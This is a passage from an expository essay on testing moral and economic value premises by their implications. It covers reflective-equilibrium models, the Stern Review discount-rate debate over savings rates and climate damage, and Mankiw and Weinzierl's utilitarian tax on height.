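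Eggleston's proposal gives people who test values by simulation another way to respond to an absurd outcome. They can keep the premise, still feel that the outcome is unacceptable, and regard the feeling as a useful habit. But a useful belief may be false. Someone who thinks obedience to the ruler is the only good will approve of the subjects' horror at rebellion, and their horror doesn't make the doctrine more likely to be true. If moral truth is independent of us, Eggleston's additional test therefore needs an argument that a theory is more likely to be true when an intuition is good to have by that theory's standards. The test is more plausible as advice about which moral outlook to live with.

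### Fanciful cases

In 1951 Rawls excluded all judgements about hypothetical cases and preferred cases of a kind that come up in ordinary life. His rule would exclude many of the best-known tests of moral principles, which involve unlikely events such as a runaway trolley or a person being kidnapped to keep a violinist alive. R. M. Hare later argued that our intuitions come from an upbringing that prepared us for the situations we were likely to meet, so we have little reason to trust them in situations nobody meets.

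The main defence of fanciful cases is that their author can stipulate the facts, which leaves fewer factual assumptions to blame. If the trolley will certainly kill five people unless it kills one, nobody can escape the conflict by supposing that it might stop in time. The author can also change one feature at a time, such as whether the person who dies is on a side track or on a bridge, which is seldom possible with real events.

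How well this defence works depends on the scope of the premise. A rule meant only for hospitals is not refuted by its failure in a world of teleporting surgeons. But "an act is right if and only if it produces the most well-being" covers every possible act, so its defenders can't dismiss a counterexample for being rare. They can still dismiss the verdict if the people who gave it did not really accept the case's stipulations. Someone who is asked whether to push a heavy man off a bridge to stop a trolley may unconsciously doubt that his body would stop it. Her answer is then about a different case, in which pushing him kills him and saves no one.

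A fanciful case makes it clearer which premise is at fault, but the verdict on it is often less reliable. When a realistic case also counts against that premise, each case makes up for some of the other's weakness.

### A model with weights

Complaints about reflective equilibrium are hard to settle while "fitting together" remains a metaphor. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) replaces the metaphor with a calculation. In its model, a person has commitments (the statements she accepts) and a theory (a set of principles). She starts with initial commitments, then alternates between choosing the theory that scores best with her current commitments and choosing the commitments that score best with that theory. She stops when neither step changes anything.

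Three quantities between 0 and 1 determine the score.

- Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply adds 1 to a penalty, and each consequence of the theory that she hasn't accepted adds 0.3.
- Faithfulness measures how many of the initial commitments survive. Each one that she has dropped or now denies adds 1 to a separate penalty.
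- Systematicity is higher when fewer principles have more consequences.

For account and faithfulness, one divides the penalty by the number of questions in the topic, squares the result and subtracts it from 1. Systematicity is 1 minus the square of (p − 1)/c, where p is the number of principles and c the number of statements that follow from them, the principles included. The total score Z is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

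Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

An example in Freivogel (2023), *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, has just four statements:

- Judge: a judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters.
- Switch: a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- Bridge: a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will kill five.
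- Principle: one must let five people die if saving them requires killing another.

Suppose someone starts out accepting Judge, Switch and Bridge. She can adopt Principle as her theory, which accounts for Judge and Bridge by implying them but contradicts Switch. Or she can list the three verdicts as separate principles, which fits her verdicts almost perfectly but doesn't explain any of them.

| Theory | Penalty | Account | Systematicity |
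|---|---|---|---|
| Principle alone | 1 + 0.3 | 0.894 | 1 |
| The three verdicts as a list | 0.3 | 0.994 | 0.75 |

Whatever the weights, either Principle or the list scores highest. With Freivogel's weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, Principle scores 0.942 and the list 0.909, so she adopts Principle. She then reconsiders her commitments. If she accepts Principle but keeps Switch, the verdict that the bystander may divert the trolley, she scores 0.966. If she gives up Switch and accepts everything that Principle implies, she scores 0.994, so she keeps the premise and gives up the verdict. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who had long held the same verdict, also gave it up in 2008.

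Other weights lead elsewhere, as the same formulas show:

| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | Principle | Switch | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | accepted | rejected | 0.994 |
| 0.45, 0.05, 0.50 | rejected | accepted | 0.988 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | accepted | accepted | 0.981 |

She adopts Principle if systematicity has more than two-fifths of the weight of account. She then gives up Switch if account has more weight than faithfulness. In the last row, account has less weight, so she scores highest by accepting a principle and a verdict that contradict each other. Beisbart and colleagues don't count this as a reflective equilibrium because they also require the theory and the commitments to be consistent, so she can't reach an equilibrium with those weights.

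The result doesn't always depend on the weights. Suppose she thinks of another principle, that one may redirect an existing danger towards fewer people but may not create a new one. It plausibly implies all three of her verdicts, and therefore also implies that Principle is false. With this fifth statement added to the topic, the new principle scores 0.986 for account and the old one 0.898, while both score 1 for systematicity, so the new one scores higher overall under any weights that count account at all. If she then accepts all its consequences, her total score is 1, the highest possible, again whatever the weights. Her verdict about the switch looked expendable only because she hadn't thought of a principle that explained it. Philosophers who accept an uncomfortable outcome because the alternative is an untidy list of exceptions may also be missing such a principle.

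The scoring can also lead a person to give up a verdict that conflicts with nothing else she believes. Beisbart and colleagues use an example with seven statements. The first implies the third, fourth and fifth and the negation of the sixth. The second implies the fifth, sixth and seventh and the negation of the fourth. One run weights account at 0.35, systematicity at 0.55 and faithfulness at 0.10, and the person starts out accepting the last five statements. She adopts the second and third as her principles and gives up the fourth. She then drops the third from her theory to make it simpler, and finally stops accepting it, although it is consistent with everything else she believes.

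Dropping that last commitment raises her score by only about 0.001 under the model's formulas. She would have kept it if faithfulness had more than a third of the weight of account. The model cannot record that she might be much surer of this statement than of the others. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and think that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add. Such weights would matter a lot in ethics, because without them a person gives up the belief that torture is wrong as readily as a doubtful opinion about etiquette.

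The model nevertheless answers the charge that reflective equilibrium is too vague to assess. Beisbart and colleagues prove that no step lowers the score and that the process always ends. From 500 random sets of initial commitments, 95 per cent of runs ended at the highest possible score, and in 75 per cent of those (about 71 per cent of all runs) the commitments also matched the theory's consequences exactly. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent (about 57 per cent of all runs). They also think the old dispute over whether the method is too conservative can't be settled until someone specifies the weights.

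These figures don't measure progress towards independent moral truth, because moral truth isn't an input to the score. Someone who starts with the belief in random killing from Kelly and McGrath's example, and a few judgements that fit it, could also reach a perfect score.

### Agents who meet one case at a time

In that model a person can survey every relevant statement before she revises anything, whereas real people hear of cases one at a time and react to each before hearing the next. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled this case-by-case process to see whether people who reflect separately would reach the same equilibrium.

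The model represents each case as a string of yes-or-no answers about its features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest proportion of features in which another case may differ from it and still fall under the principle. If the central case is YYYN and the tolerance is 0.25, the principle covers YYYN and the four cases that differ from it in one feature.

Suppose the topic is which lies are permissible, and the four questions are whether the lie spares someone harm, whether the liar tells it for another person's benefit, whether the person deceived would approve afterwards, and whether other people join in. If YYYN is the central case, the clearest example of a permissible lie is one that a single person tells to protect someone who would approve afterwards. A lie that keeps a birthday party secret spares nobody any harm, and several people join in,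 so it is NYYY. It differs from the central case in two of the four features, and the principle excludes it even though it seems perfectly all right.

An agent in the model can respond in four ways. She can ignore the intuition and reject the lie. She can postpone the case, but when she returns to it the intuition has gone and she applies her principle. She can raise her tolerance to 0.5, which extends the principle from five to eleven of the sixteen possible cases. Or she can move the central case, and the smallest sufficient move is to YYYY or NYYN.

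Two agents who both choose to move the centre may therefore move it to different cases. Each new principle covers five cases, but the two principles share only two, so the agents now disagree about six cases out of sixteen. One of the six is a lie that someone tells alone for another person's benefit, that spares no one any harm, and that the person deceived would not approve of. The agent with NYYN at the centre accepts this lie and the other rejects it, even though both began with the same principle and had the same intuition about the party.

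Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten such agents. Some moved the central case 90 to 100 per cent of the time, some changed the tolerance that often, and others chose responses at random. The share of cases that came with an intuition varied from 2 to 100 per cent. An agent reached equilibrium once she had sorted every case in agreement with her principle, which the rules guaranteed would happen.

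When ten agents started with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. When they all started with the same principle, they agreed more often but still reached different equilibria, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions. Each additional intuition can create a conflict that two agents resolve differently. With only five features, Baumgaertner and Lassiter count 128 non-trivial equilibria, so two agents who ended up in them at random would agree less than one time in a hundred.

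Agents who changed their tolerance diverged less than those who moved the central case, since they had fewer options. But some of them lowered their tolerance so far that they accepted no cases, not even the central one. The number of equilibria stayed low when all the agents had the same starting principle, habits of response, ranking of features by importance and proportion of intuitions, and considered the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter doubt that any real community is like this. They also tried arranging the intuitions around a feature that every intuitively acceptable case had to have. This helped only when at most about a tenth of the cases came with an intuition.

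They argue that their simplifications make equilibrium easier to reach than it is in life, so real people should find it even harder to agree. That holds for each agent's own equilibrium but is less convincing for agreement between agents. Thomson changed her mind about the switch, but an agent in the model never reopens a case she has accepted or rejected. This guarantees that she finishes, but it also makes it harder for her to come back to a principle she has left. Two real people who disagreed about the party might later meet cases that lead them both back to a common principle, whereas an agent in the model can return to one only if it fits every case she has already sorted.

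### How much agreement to expect

Freivogel studied convergence with the model of Beisbart and colleagues, in which people can revise their earlier commitments. He randomly generated 13,000 topics, each with seven statements connected by five to eight arguments, and ran the process on every topic from two different sets of initial commitments. He also ran it on thirty topics from every possible position except the empty one. A person can accept, reject or have no view on each of the seven statements, so there are 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 such positions per topic and 65,580 runs in all. Even a single person can reach different results when options are equally good.

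Freivogel found that the method increases agreement but doesn't lead everyone to one answer. He concludes that several incompatible views on the same topic can be justified, though by no means all.

Freivogel's findings are more encouraging than those of Baumgaertner and Lassiter, partly because his agents have more in common. The two agents in a pair start from different commitments but use the same weights and recognise the same arguments as valid, which can include arguments from shared background theories. People who disagree about abortion or taxation often also disagree about weights, arguments and background theories. Freivogel also chose his weights because they tended to produce full equilibria, and he focused on runs that reached one, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether the method's best results can differ.

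*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) compares the original model with three variants over a much wider range of settings. The results depend so heavily on settings such as the number of statements and the weights that the paper draws no general conclusion about how well the models perform. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) introduces a collection of papers on the method, its formal models and its applications.

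The agents do not talk to one another in either model. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who told each other their principles and verdicts would converge faster, and they compare this with courts, where judges have to follow earlier decisions. But precedent would produce agreement just as well if the first judge had decided the case wrongly.

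## Savings rates, climate policy and the discount rate

Economists test principles of fairness between generations by working out how much people who followed them would save. Tjalling Koopmans defended this approach in 1965 in *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, a paper for the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. Earlier writers such as Frank Ramsey and Roy Harrod had ruled out from the start any principle that gives later people's well-being less weight. Koopmans thought the problem was too complicated, or at least too unfamiliar, for anyone to choose a principle without first knowing what it implies. He proposed choosing between principles "on the basis of the results of their application", and called his calculations "logical experiments".

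A public dispute over the method followed the Stern Review (online 2006, book 2007), a report on climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government. The Review estimated that unchecked climate change would be as bad as losing at least 5 per cent of the world's output every year, and perhaps 20 per cent. It recommended spending about 1 per cent a year to prevent this. Several economists applied the Review's value premises to simpler cases and derived outcomes they considered absurd, but they disagreed about which assumption caused them.

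### The Ramsey equation

Models of this kind judge a policy by a weighted sum of well-being over all future years:

W = U(C₀) + U(C₁)/(1 + δ) + U(C₂)/(1 + δ)² + …

Here C is average consumption in a given year and U(C) is the well-being people get from it. Two numbers express the value premises.

- The pure rate of time preference, δ, is the rate at which well-being loses weight for each year that it lies in the future. If δ is zero, all generations count equally.
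- The consumption elasticity, η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, well-being is the logarithm of consumption, as in Bernoulli's treatment of the St Petersburg game, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

If consumption grows at a rate g, the Ramsey equation gives the rate ρ at which to discount future goods:

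ρ = δ + ηg

Future goods therefore count for less if future people matter less or will be richer. The growth rate g is a factual assumption.

The Review set δ at 0.1 per cent a year, to allow for the possibility of human extinction, and η at 1. William Nordhaus, who had studied the economics of climate change for three decades, also set η at 1 but started with a δ of 3 per cent. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting Climate Change*, compared the two using the Review's growth rate of 1.3 per cent. The discount rate is 1.4 per cent on the Review's values and 4.3 per cent on Nordhaus's, so a loss a hundred years from now counts for one-seventeenth as much on Nordhaus's values as on the Review's.

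*Accounting for well-being*, an earlier comment by Dasgupta, reports that replacing Nordhaus's δ with Stern's in DICE, Nordhaus's computer model of the climate and the economy, raised the estimated harm of emitting a ton of carbon from about $13 to about $150. The Review's own figure was about $310, so δ accounted for much of the difference but not all of it.

### A wrinkle in the climate

Nordhaus imagined that scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that will slightly reduce world consumption forever, starting in 2200, and asked how large a one-time payment now would be worth making to remove it. In the version he published in 2007, the wrinkle destroys 0.1 per cent of consumption, and the Stern Review's values justify giving up 56 per cent of one year's world consumption. In his 2006 draft, *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, the wrinkle destroys 0.01 per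 cent and the justified payment is 15 per cent, which he called "completely absurd".

The published figure is easy to reproduce. When η is 1, losing 0.1 per cent of consumption lowers well-being by about 0.001 a year, however rich people are. With δ at 0.1 per cent, all the years from 2200 onwards together have about 825 times the weight of the present year, so the total loss is about 0.825. Giving up a share s of this year's consumption costs −ln(1 − s), which equals 0.825 when s is 56 per cent. (The same method gives about 8 per cent for the draft's wrinkle, not 15, so figures from the two versions should not be combined.)

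Other values give very different payments for the 0.1 per cent wrinkle:

| δ | η | Growth in consumption | Justified share of one year's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | Any | 56% |
| 3% | 1 | Any | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% a year | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2 | None | 45% |

Nordhaus mainly blamed the near-zero δ. He quoted Koopmans's warning against choosing a criterion too early, but replaced "an optimality criterion" with "a social discount rate", his name for δ. The substitution leaves out η, and the table shows that raising η to 2 also makes the payment trivial if consumption keeps growing. If consumption grows at 1.3 per cent a year, people in 2200 will consume about twelve times as much as people do now. A reader who finds the payment absurd may object to counting those people equally, or to impoverishing ourselves for people so much richer than we are.

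In the last row, everyone in 2200 is exactly as well off as we are, rather than richer, and the payment is back to 45 per cent. That no longer seems obviously absurd to me. We would give up less than half a year's consumption, and later people would keep more than four-fifths of a year's consumption, even after the small discount. This benefit is hard to picture because they would receive it in tiny amounts over many centuries. About half the weight in the calculation belongs to years after 2890, so someone who imagines a nuisance that lasts a few generations is judging a different case.

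### A savings rate of 97.5 per cent

Partha Dasgupta tested the same values by asking how much a whole society should save. In his model economy, output is a fixed proportion r of wealth. Wealth includes skills and natural resources as well as machines. Nothing wears out and the population is constant. The best savings rate then follows in three steps.

1. If people save a share s of their output, wealth grows at the rate sr.
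2. On the best path, the return r equals the discount rate ρ. If r were higher, people could increase total well-being by saving more, and if it were lower, by saving less. So r = δ + ηg, which makes the growth rate g = (r − δ)/η.
3. Wealth and consumption grow at the same rate on this path, so sr = (r − δ)/η, and therefore

s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

With a return of 4 per cent and the Review's values, the savings rate s is 3.9/4, or 97.5 per cent. Dasgupta called this rate "patently absurd", since people would have to live on a fortieth of what they produced. At the time, the United Kingdom saved about 15 per cent of its output. In the model, consumption under the 97.5 per cent rate would take more than a century to overtake consumption under a 15 per cent rate.

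| δ | η | Best savings rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 97.5% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 32.5% |
| 3% | 1 | 25% |

Dasgupta had little objection to the Review's δ but criticized its η. He argued that an elasticity of 1 implies that people should make huge sacrifices for later generations even if those generations will be much better off. In 2008 he recommended considering values from 2 to 3, and perhaps higher.

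But raising δ to 3 per cent reduces the savings rate even more than raising η to 3, so the formula alone does not show that η was too low. Dasgupta concluded that it was because he already believed that later people should count about as much as we do. Someone surer about η than about δ could use the same calculation to argue for a high δ. Matching the British rate of 15 per cent would take an η of 6.5 or a δ of 3.4 per cent.

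Readers could easily misidentify the premise Dasgupta was attacking. *Dasgupta vs Stern*, a post on the website of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, reported that he found it ridiculous to treat generations alike. After the economist Brad DeLong objected, the post's writer admitted that this was Nordhaus's complaint and that Dasgupta's was about the difference in well-being between present and future generations.

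### Blaming the model economy

DeLong also thought that Dasgupta's own argument failed. In a reply quoted by the economist Arnold Kling on Econlib, he said that Dasgupta had forgotten how far output in his model differs from reported GDP, and that the right ratio of consumption to output was 77.5 per cent, which is "far from absurd". Kling explained the figure by technical progress, a factual assumption that Dasgupta had left out. He imagined an islander whose fruit trees yield 3 per cent more each year without any new planting.

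The arithmetic fits his explanation. With a 4 per cent return and the Review's values, consumption should grow by 3.9 per cent a year. If technical progress provides 3 points of that growth, saving has to provide only 0.9, which requires a savings rate of 0.9/4, or 22.5 per cent. But Kling doubted that anyone could defend 3 per cent a year of pure technical progress. At 1 per cent, the same calculation gives a savings rate of 72.5 per cent, which most people would still reject. DeLong himself agreed with most of Dasgupta's main point and thought the Review should have tried values of η from 1 to 5.

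Dasgupta replied that his model already counts every kind of capital, including knowledge and skills. People become more productive only because someone invested in something, so there is no separate source of growth left to add. Adding one would also allow consumption to grow faster than any constant rate, which no economy has managed for long.

Kathryn Smith identified a different factual assumption in Dasgupta's model, that the return on saving stays at 4 per cent however much people have already saved. In most models of climate policy, the return falls as capital accumulates, because each extra machine adds less than the one before. Smith (2010) found in *Stern, climate policy and saving rates* that the best savings rate in DICE never exceeds 32 per cent with the Review's values, or 26 per cent with an η of 2.

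An earlier version of Smith's paper (2009) explains why. Suppose that capital earns a share α of all income, that a fraction d of it wears out each year, and that technical progress raises output per person at a rate x. With a constant population, the economy eventually settles at

s = α(d + x)/(d + δ + ηx)

Under the Review's values the last fraction is slightly less than 1, so people save slightly less than α, which economists usually put at about 0.3. With an α of 0.3, 5 per cent of capital wearing out each year and progress of 1.3 per cent, the formula gives 29.5 per cent. Changing η to 2 gives 24.5 per cent, and also raising δ to 1.5 per cent gives about 21 per cent. Smith's results from DICE for the year 2155 are similar, at 26, 24 and 21 per cent. (These rates include saving to replace worn-out capital, which Dasgupta's economy doesn't need.)

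Smith thinks a savings rate is unreasonable if it burdens the poorest generation too heavily. Rates near 100 per cent plainly do, whereas 30 per cent might not. She concludes that anyone who criticises Stern's values for the savings rate they imply must also defend the assumption of constant returns.

Dasgupta (2008) defends using such a simple economy. He argues that large climate models are too complicated for anyone to trace what causes what, and that the chosen values should lead to reasonable outcomes in possible worlds as well as in the world we think we know. According to Smith, the economist Kenneth Arrow went further and asked for a morally acceptable savings rate under any "physically possible" technology. On this view it doesn't matter that real returns diminish, because if later people's well-being counts as much as ours, it does so in every economy.

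This is a reasonable demand on a moral principle, but it makes the verdict harder to trust. Our sense of how much saving is too much comes from economies in which saving eventually yields less and less. In Dasgupta's economy, every sum that people set aside keeps earning 4 per cent for ever, so the first few generations can make all later ones enormously rich. Living on a fortieth of output still sounds intolerable, but nobody has experience of the benefits that so much saving would bring to later generations.

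The Australian economist John Quiggin objected to another part of the setup in *The equity premium and the Stern Review* (2006). He pointed out that safe government bonds yielded only 1 or 2 per cent, so an unlimited supply of safe investments at 4 per cent could not exist. But a lower return alone would not rescue the Review's values, because Dasgupta's formula still gives a savings rate of 90 per cent at a return of 1 per cent. Like Smith's objection, Quiggin's matters because it challenges the assumption that the supply is unlimited.

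Quiggin also questioned whether η could be a single number. The standard theory uses it to measure aversion to risk, to inequality among people alive now, and to inequality between generations. Plausible values of η imply that shares should earn at most half a percentage point more than government bonds, but American shares have historically earned about six points more. If attitudes to risk and inequality need separate numbers, a savings rate can be evidence against η as a measure of fairness between generations without being evidence against its other uses.

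### Stern's reply

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Stern and four co-authors replied to their critics that the best savings rate depends on technical progress and the structure of production (Dietz, Anderson and colleagues, 2007). They argued that if technical progress contributes enough to growth, the Review's values are consistent with the rates at which people already save.

They also denied that the Review's high estimate of climate damage came only from its ethics. They calculated the damage with and without uncertainty about the climate, using the Review's values and then a critic's. The figures are the share of consumption, lost permanently, that would be equally bad:

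| Values | Best guesses only | Uncertainty included |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 1.5%, η = 2 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| δ = 0.1%, η = 1 | 3.5% | 10.9% |

Changing the values multiplies the damage by about six if the model uses only best guesses, and by about ten if it includes the chance of much worse outcomes. The worst outcomes lie mostly in the distant future, so a high discount rate gives them little weight. A critic who doesn't find the 10.9 per cent figure credible therefore can't assume that the values alone produced it.

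Dietz and colleagues added that the Review's policy did not depend on models like these. Only one of the thirteen chapters in the Review's first half used one to estimate total damage, and they considered it dangerous to base policy mainly on such estimates. They thought it most important to compare particular harms, such as shortages of food and water, with the cost of specific ways to reduce emissions. If they are right, one can reject the savings rate, revise η and still support the policy.

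### The opposite absurdity

Nordhaus's repair, a higher δ, leads to outcomes that many people find at least as bad. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit pointed out in 1992 that at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, one life now outweighs about 2.6 million lives 500 years from now (1.03^500).

Parfit (1983) had made the argument earlier, in *The Further Future*, using deaths from escaped radiation. He wrote that at a discount rate of 5 per cent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (The ratio after 400 years is about 300 million, and it takes about 425 years to reach a billion.) He separated the uncertainty of distant deaths from their distance in time. We may be less sure that distant deaths will happen, since someone could invent a remedy in the meantime. That justifies a lower estimate of the number of deaths, but not caring less about deaths that will in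 fact occur, as a positive δ requires.

A high δ also discriminates among people who are alive now. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) illustrates this with generations 25 years apart. At 3 per cent, the lifetime well-being of people aged 50 or more counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. Dietz and colleagues calculated that at 2 per cent, someone born in 1972 counts twice as much as someone born in 2007.

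The wrinkle example can also be reversed to test a higher δ. If the climate were going to permanently halve the world's consumption from 2200, preventing this would be worth only about 7 per cent of one year's consumption now, given a δ of 3 per cent and an η of 1. Anyone who rejects both this result and the 56 per cent payment has to look for a value of δ in between, a higher η, or a different kind of formula.

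Arrow proposed a different formula in which, as Dasgupta describes it, each generation gives extra weight to its own well-being and equal weight to that of all later generations. A life now would then outweigh a life in 500 years by no more than it outweighs one in 50 years, and the ratio could not reach the millions. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, also defends a positive δ by appealing to partiality between generations, comparable to the special concern people may have for those close to them. Dasgupta objects that partiality belongs to private life, and that public officials should not let personal interests affect their judgement.

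### Telling the two repairs apart

Raising δ and raising η both increase the discount rate when consumption is growing, but they have opposite effects when it is falling. If consumption falls by 1 per cent a year for a century, people end up with about 37 per cent of what we have. An extra unit of consumption for them is then worth about a seventh of a unit for us if δ is 3 per cent and η is 1, but almost seven units if δ is 0.1 per cent and η is 2.

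I doubt that many people would defend the first of these figures. Dasgupta observes that several countries in sub-Saharan Africa did get poorer between 1970 and 2000, so the case is plausible. It is a useful second test because it still raises the question of fairness between generations but drops the assumption, shared by the wrinkle and the savings calculation, that later people will be rich. It supports raising η rather than δ.

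A higher η must also be judged by how much redistribution it implies among people alive today. Dietz and colleagues considered taking a dollar from one person and giving it to another with a fifth of the income. If η is 2, a dollar is worth 25 times as much to the poorer person, so the transfer is an improvement even if almost 96 per cent of the money is lost. They found this hard to believe and preferred values between 1 and 1.5.

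Dasgupta compared two people who consume $360 and $36,000 a year. If η is 1, a 1 per cent loss is equally bad for both. If η is 2, a 1 per cent loss to the poor person is as bad as a 50 per cent loss to the rich one, and if η is 3, it is as bad as a 93 per cent loss. Anyone who rejects the last comparison can't use an η of 3 to bring the savings rate down to 32.5 per cent. However, Dasgupta distrusted judgments about transfers from rich to poor and preferred the savings test, because people who think about such transfers also worry that redistribution will weaken the incentive to work.

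### What economists changed

Stern changed his mind about η. In 2007 Dietz and colleagues, including Stern, wrote that an η of 2 did not appear credible. By 2008, according to Smith, Stern said he would use an η of 2 "with the value of hindsight", though he kept δ close to zero. The critics had pressed him to raise η, but the timing alone doesn't show that the savings calculation persuaded him. His own group had already acknowledged that the Review's combination of values put a very high weight on the future.

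The 2007 version of Nordhaus's DICE model, as Smith describes it, has a δ of 1.5 per cent and an η of 2, where Nordhaus had earlier used 3 per cent and 1. Lowering δ gives more weight to future generations, but with growth of 1.3 per cent the higher η offsets most of that change, and the discount rate only falls from 4.3 to 4.1 per cent. Nordhaus held that the two numbers should together match the returns investors get, so lowering δ meant raising η. An economist who sets δ in this way is describing markets, and a verdict that the result is unfair gives him little reason to change it. Dietz and colleagues objected that no market reveals how a generation values protecting the climate for people a century or more away.

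Arrow comes closest to the pattern Koopmans recommended. He found the savings rates that follow from a near-zero δ morally unacceptable, and he proposed a principle that favours one's own generation. But Mogensen reports that moral philosophers broadly agree that δ should be zero, and suggests that they may have overlooked the reasons for partiality.

Economists are more divided. Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The most common answer for δ was zero, the median was 0.5 per cent and the mean was 1.1 per cent. The median answer for η was 1. Most experts did not simply apply the Ramsey equation when they recommended a discount rate for public projects, but more than three-quarters found 2 per cent acceptable. The same four researchers later surveyed philosophers and gave the result in the title of their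 2023 paper, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*.

The economists' median values, like Stern's, do badly on the wrinkle and savings-rate tests. With a δ of 0.5 per cent and an η of 1, removing the wrinkle is worth about 7 per cent of one year's consumption, and the best savings rate in Dasgupta's economy is 87.5 per cent. The medians come from separate questions, so no expert necessarily holds both. But an expert who does, and who agrees with Dasgupta that such a savings rate is absurd, must either conclude that the model economy is wrong or give up one of the values.

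## A tax on height and Oregon's list of medical treatments

Stern's critics could bring his savings rates down to familiar levels by changing one number, but some value premises lead to unwelcome outcomes that no such change removes. In *The Optimal Taxation of Height*, Mankiw and Weinzierl (2009) calculated how a utilitarian government would tax American men, and found that it would make a tall man pay thousands of dollars a year more than a short man with the same income. Oregon got an equally unwelcome result in 1990, when it ranked medical treatments by health gained per dollar and the list placed dental caps next to emergency surgery. Mankiw and Weinzierl left readers to decide what the height tax refutes, while Oregon dropped its value premise almost at once, although it had good reason to suspect its data.

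### Why a utilitarian would tax height

A utilitarian government wants the greatest total well-being, and an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. In 1897 the economist Francis Edgeworth pointed out that if such a government knew everyone's earning power, it would tax and subsidise people until they all had the same income. William Vickrey and James Mirrlees later explained that the government can't do this because it sees only income, which depends on effort as well as ability, and people will stop earning more than the average if they lose everything above it. Their model finds the tax schedule that produces the most well-being, given that people choose how much to work in response to it.

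A visible trait that people cannot change makes the government's problem easier. Economists call such a trait a tag. If tall people earn more on average, the government can move money from the tall to the short without reducing anyone's reward for an extra hour of work. Any fixed trait that goes with earning power will serve, whatever the reason for the connection. One study that Mankiw and Weinzierl discuss attributes the higher pay of tall men to the confidence they gained as tall teenagers. Another attributes it to care and nutrition in early childhood, which affect both height and cognitive ability. The case for the tax is the same under either explanation. (They ignore the possibility that parents would give their children a less healthy start in order to keep them short.)

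In their model, a man who consumes c and earns y at an hourly wage w has well-being

u = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ) − (α/σ)(y/w)^σ

The first term is the benefit of consumption and the second is the burden of work. γ is the consumption elasticity that climate economists write as η, and Mankiw and Weinzierl set it at 1.5. An extra dollar adds c^(−γ) to a man's well-being, so raising his well-being slightly costs the government an amount proportional to c^γ. If the average of c^γ is lower among the short than among the tall, the same gain in well-being costs less among the short, and the government should send them more money until the two averages are equal. If γ is 1, the averages are equal when short and tall men consume the same amount on average.

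### The tax schedule

Mankiw and Weinzierl used survey data on 1,738 white American men who were between 32 and 39 in 1996 and worked full time. They left out women and other races so that height would not stand in for sex or race.

| | Short (under 70 inches) | Medium (70 to 72) | Tall (over 72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the sample | 533 | 778 | 427 |
| Mean hourly wage | $14.84 | $16.74 | $17.28 |
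| Average income under the height tax | $36,693 | $43,032 | $44,489 |
| Average consumption under the height tax | $41,603 | $41,407 | $41,319 |
| Average transfer, as a share of income | receive 13.4% | pay 3.8% | pay 7.1% |
| Tax on an income of $50,000 | $1,411 | $5,444 | $5,976 |

A tall man earning $50,000 pays about $4,500 more in tax than a short man with the same income. Most of the difference comes at the boundary between the short and medium groups, where a man of 70 inches pays $4,033 more than a man of 69 inches. Moving from the medium group to the tall one adds only $532. Dividing the men into more groups would presumably make the increases more gradual, but would need a larger sample.

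Even a tax that ignores height would transfer money to short men, because they earn less. In the same model, the best such tax gives them 5.7 per cent of their average income, so the height tax more than doubles the transfer. To do as much good without using height, the government would need a windfall of 0.19 per cent of national income, which in 2008 was about $24 billion, or roughly $80 per American.

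Other settings change the size of the tax but do not eliminate it. When Mankiw and Weinzierl raised γ from 0.75 to 3.5, the transfer to short men rose from 12.8 to 14.0 per cent of their income. When they varied the elasticity of work with respect to pay from 0.2 to 3, the transfer rose from 11.2 to 31.7 per cent. Dasgupta lowered savings rates by raising the consumption elasticity, but raising that elasticity here, where it is γ, makes the outcome slightly worse.

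In early 2025 a reader, Bryant Xia, noticed that one of the published equations didn't weight each height group by its share of the population. Mankiw and Weinzierl corrected the equation in *Corrigendum to "The Optimal Taxation of Height"* and confirmed that their simulation code had never contained the error.

Two features of the schedule are harder to accept than the headline figure. First, tall men have higher well-being on average than short men under the height-blind tax, because they earn higher wages, but the height tax reverses this. A utilitarian government tries to equalise the benefit each person would get from another dollar and the burden of doing another dollar's worth of work, so it demands more work from those who can earn more easily, even if they end up worse off. Second, the tax is crude. Compared with the height-blind schedule, it cuts the annual subsidy to a tall man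 earning $5.51 an hour by about $1,000 and lowers the annual tax bill of a short man earning $63.53 an hour by about $3,200.

### Responses to the height tax

Mankiw and Weinzierl say that most people who hear of the proposal recoil from it or find it funny, though they don't report a survey. They describe four ways to respond.

One response is to accept the tax on height. Anyone who does should also consider taxing other fixed traits that predict income, and the paper suggests that the ideal basis for such a tax might one day be a person's genes.

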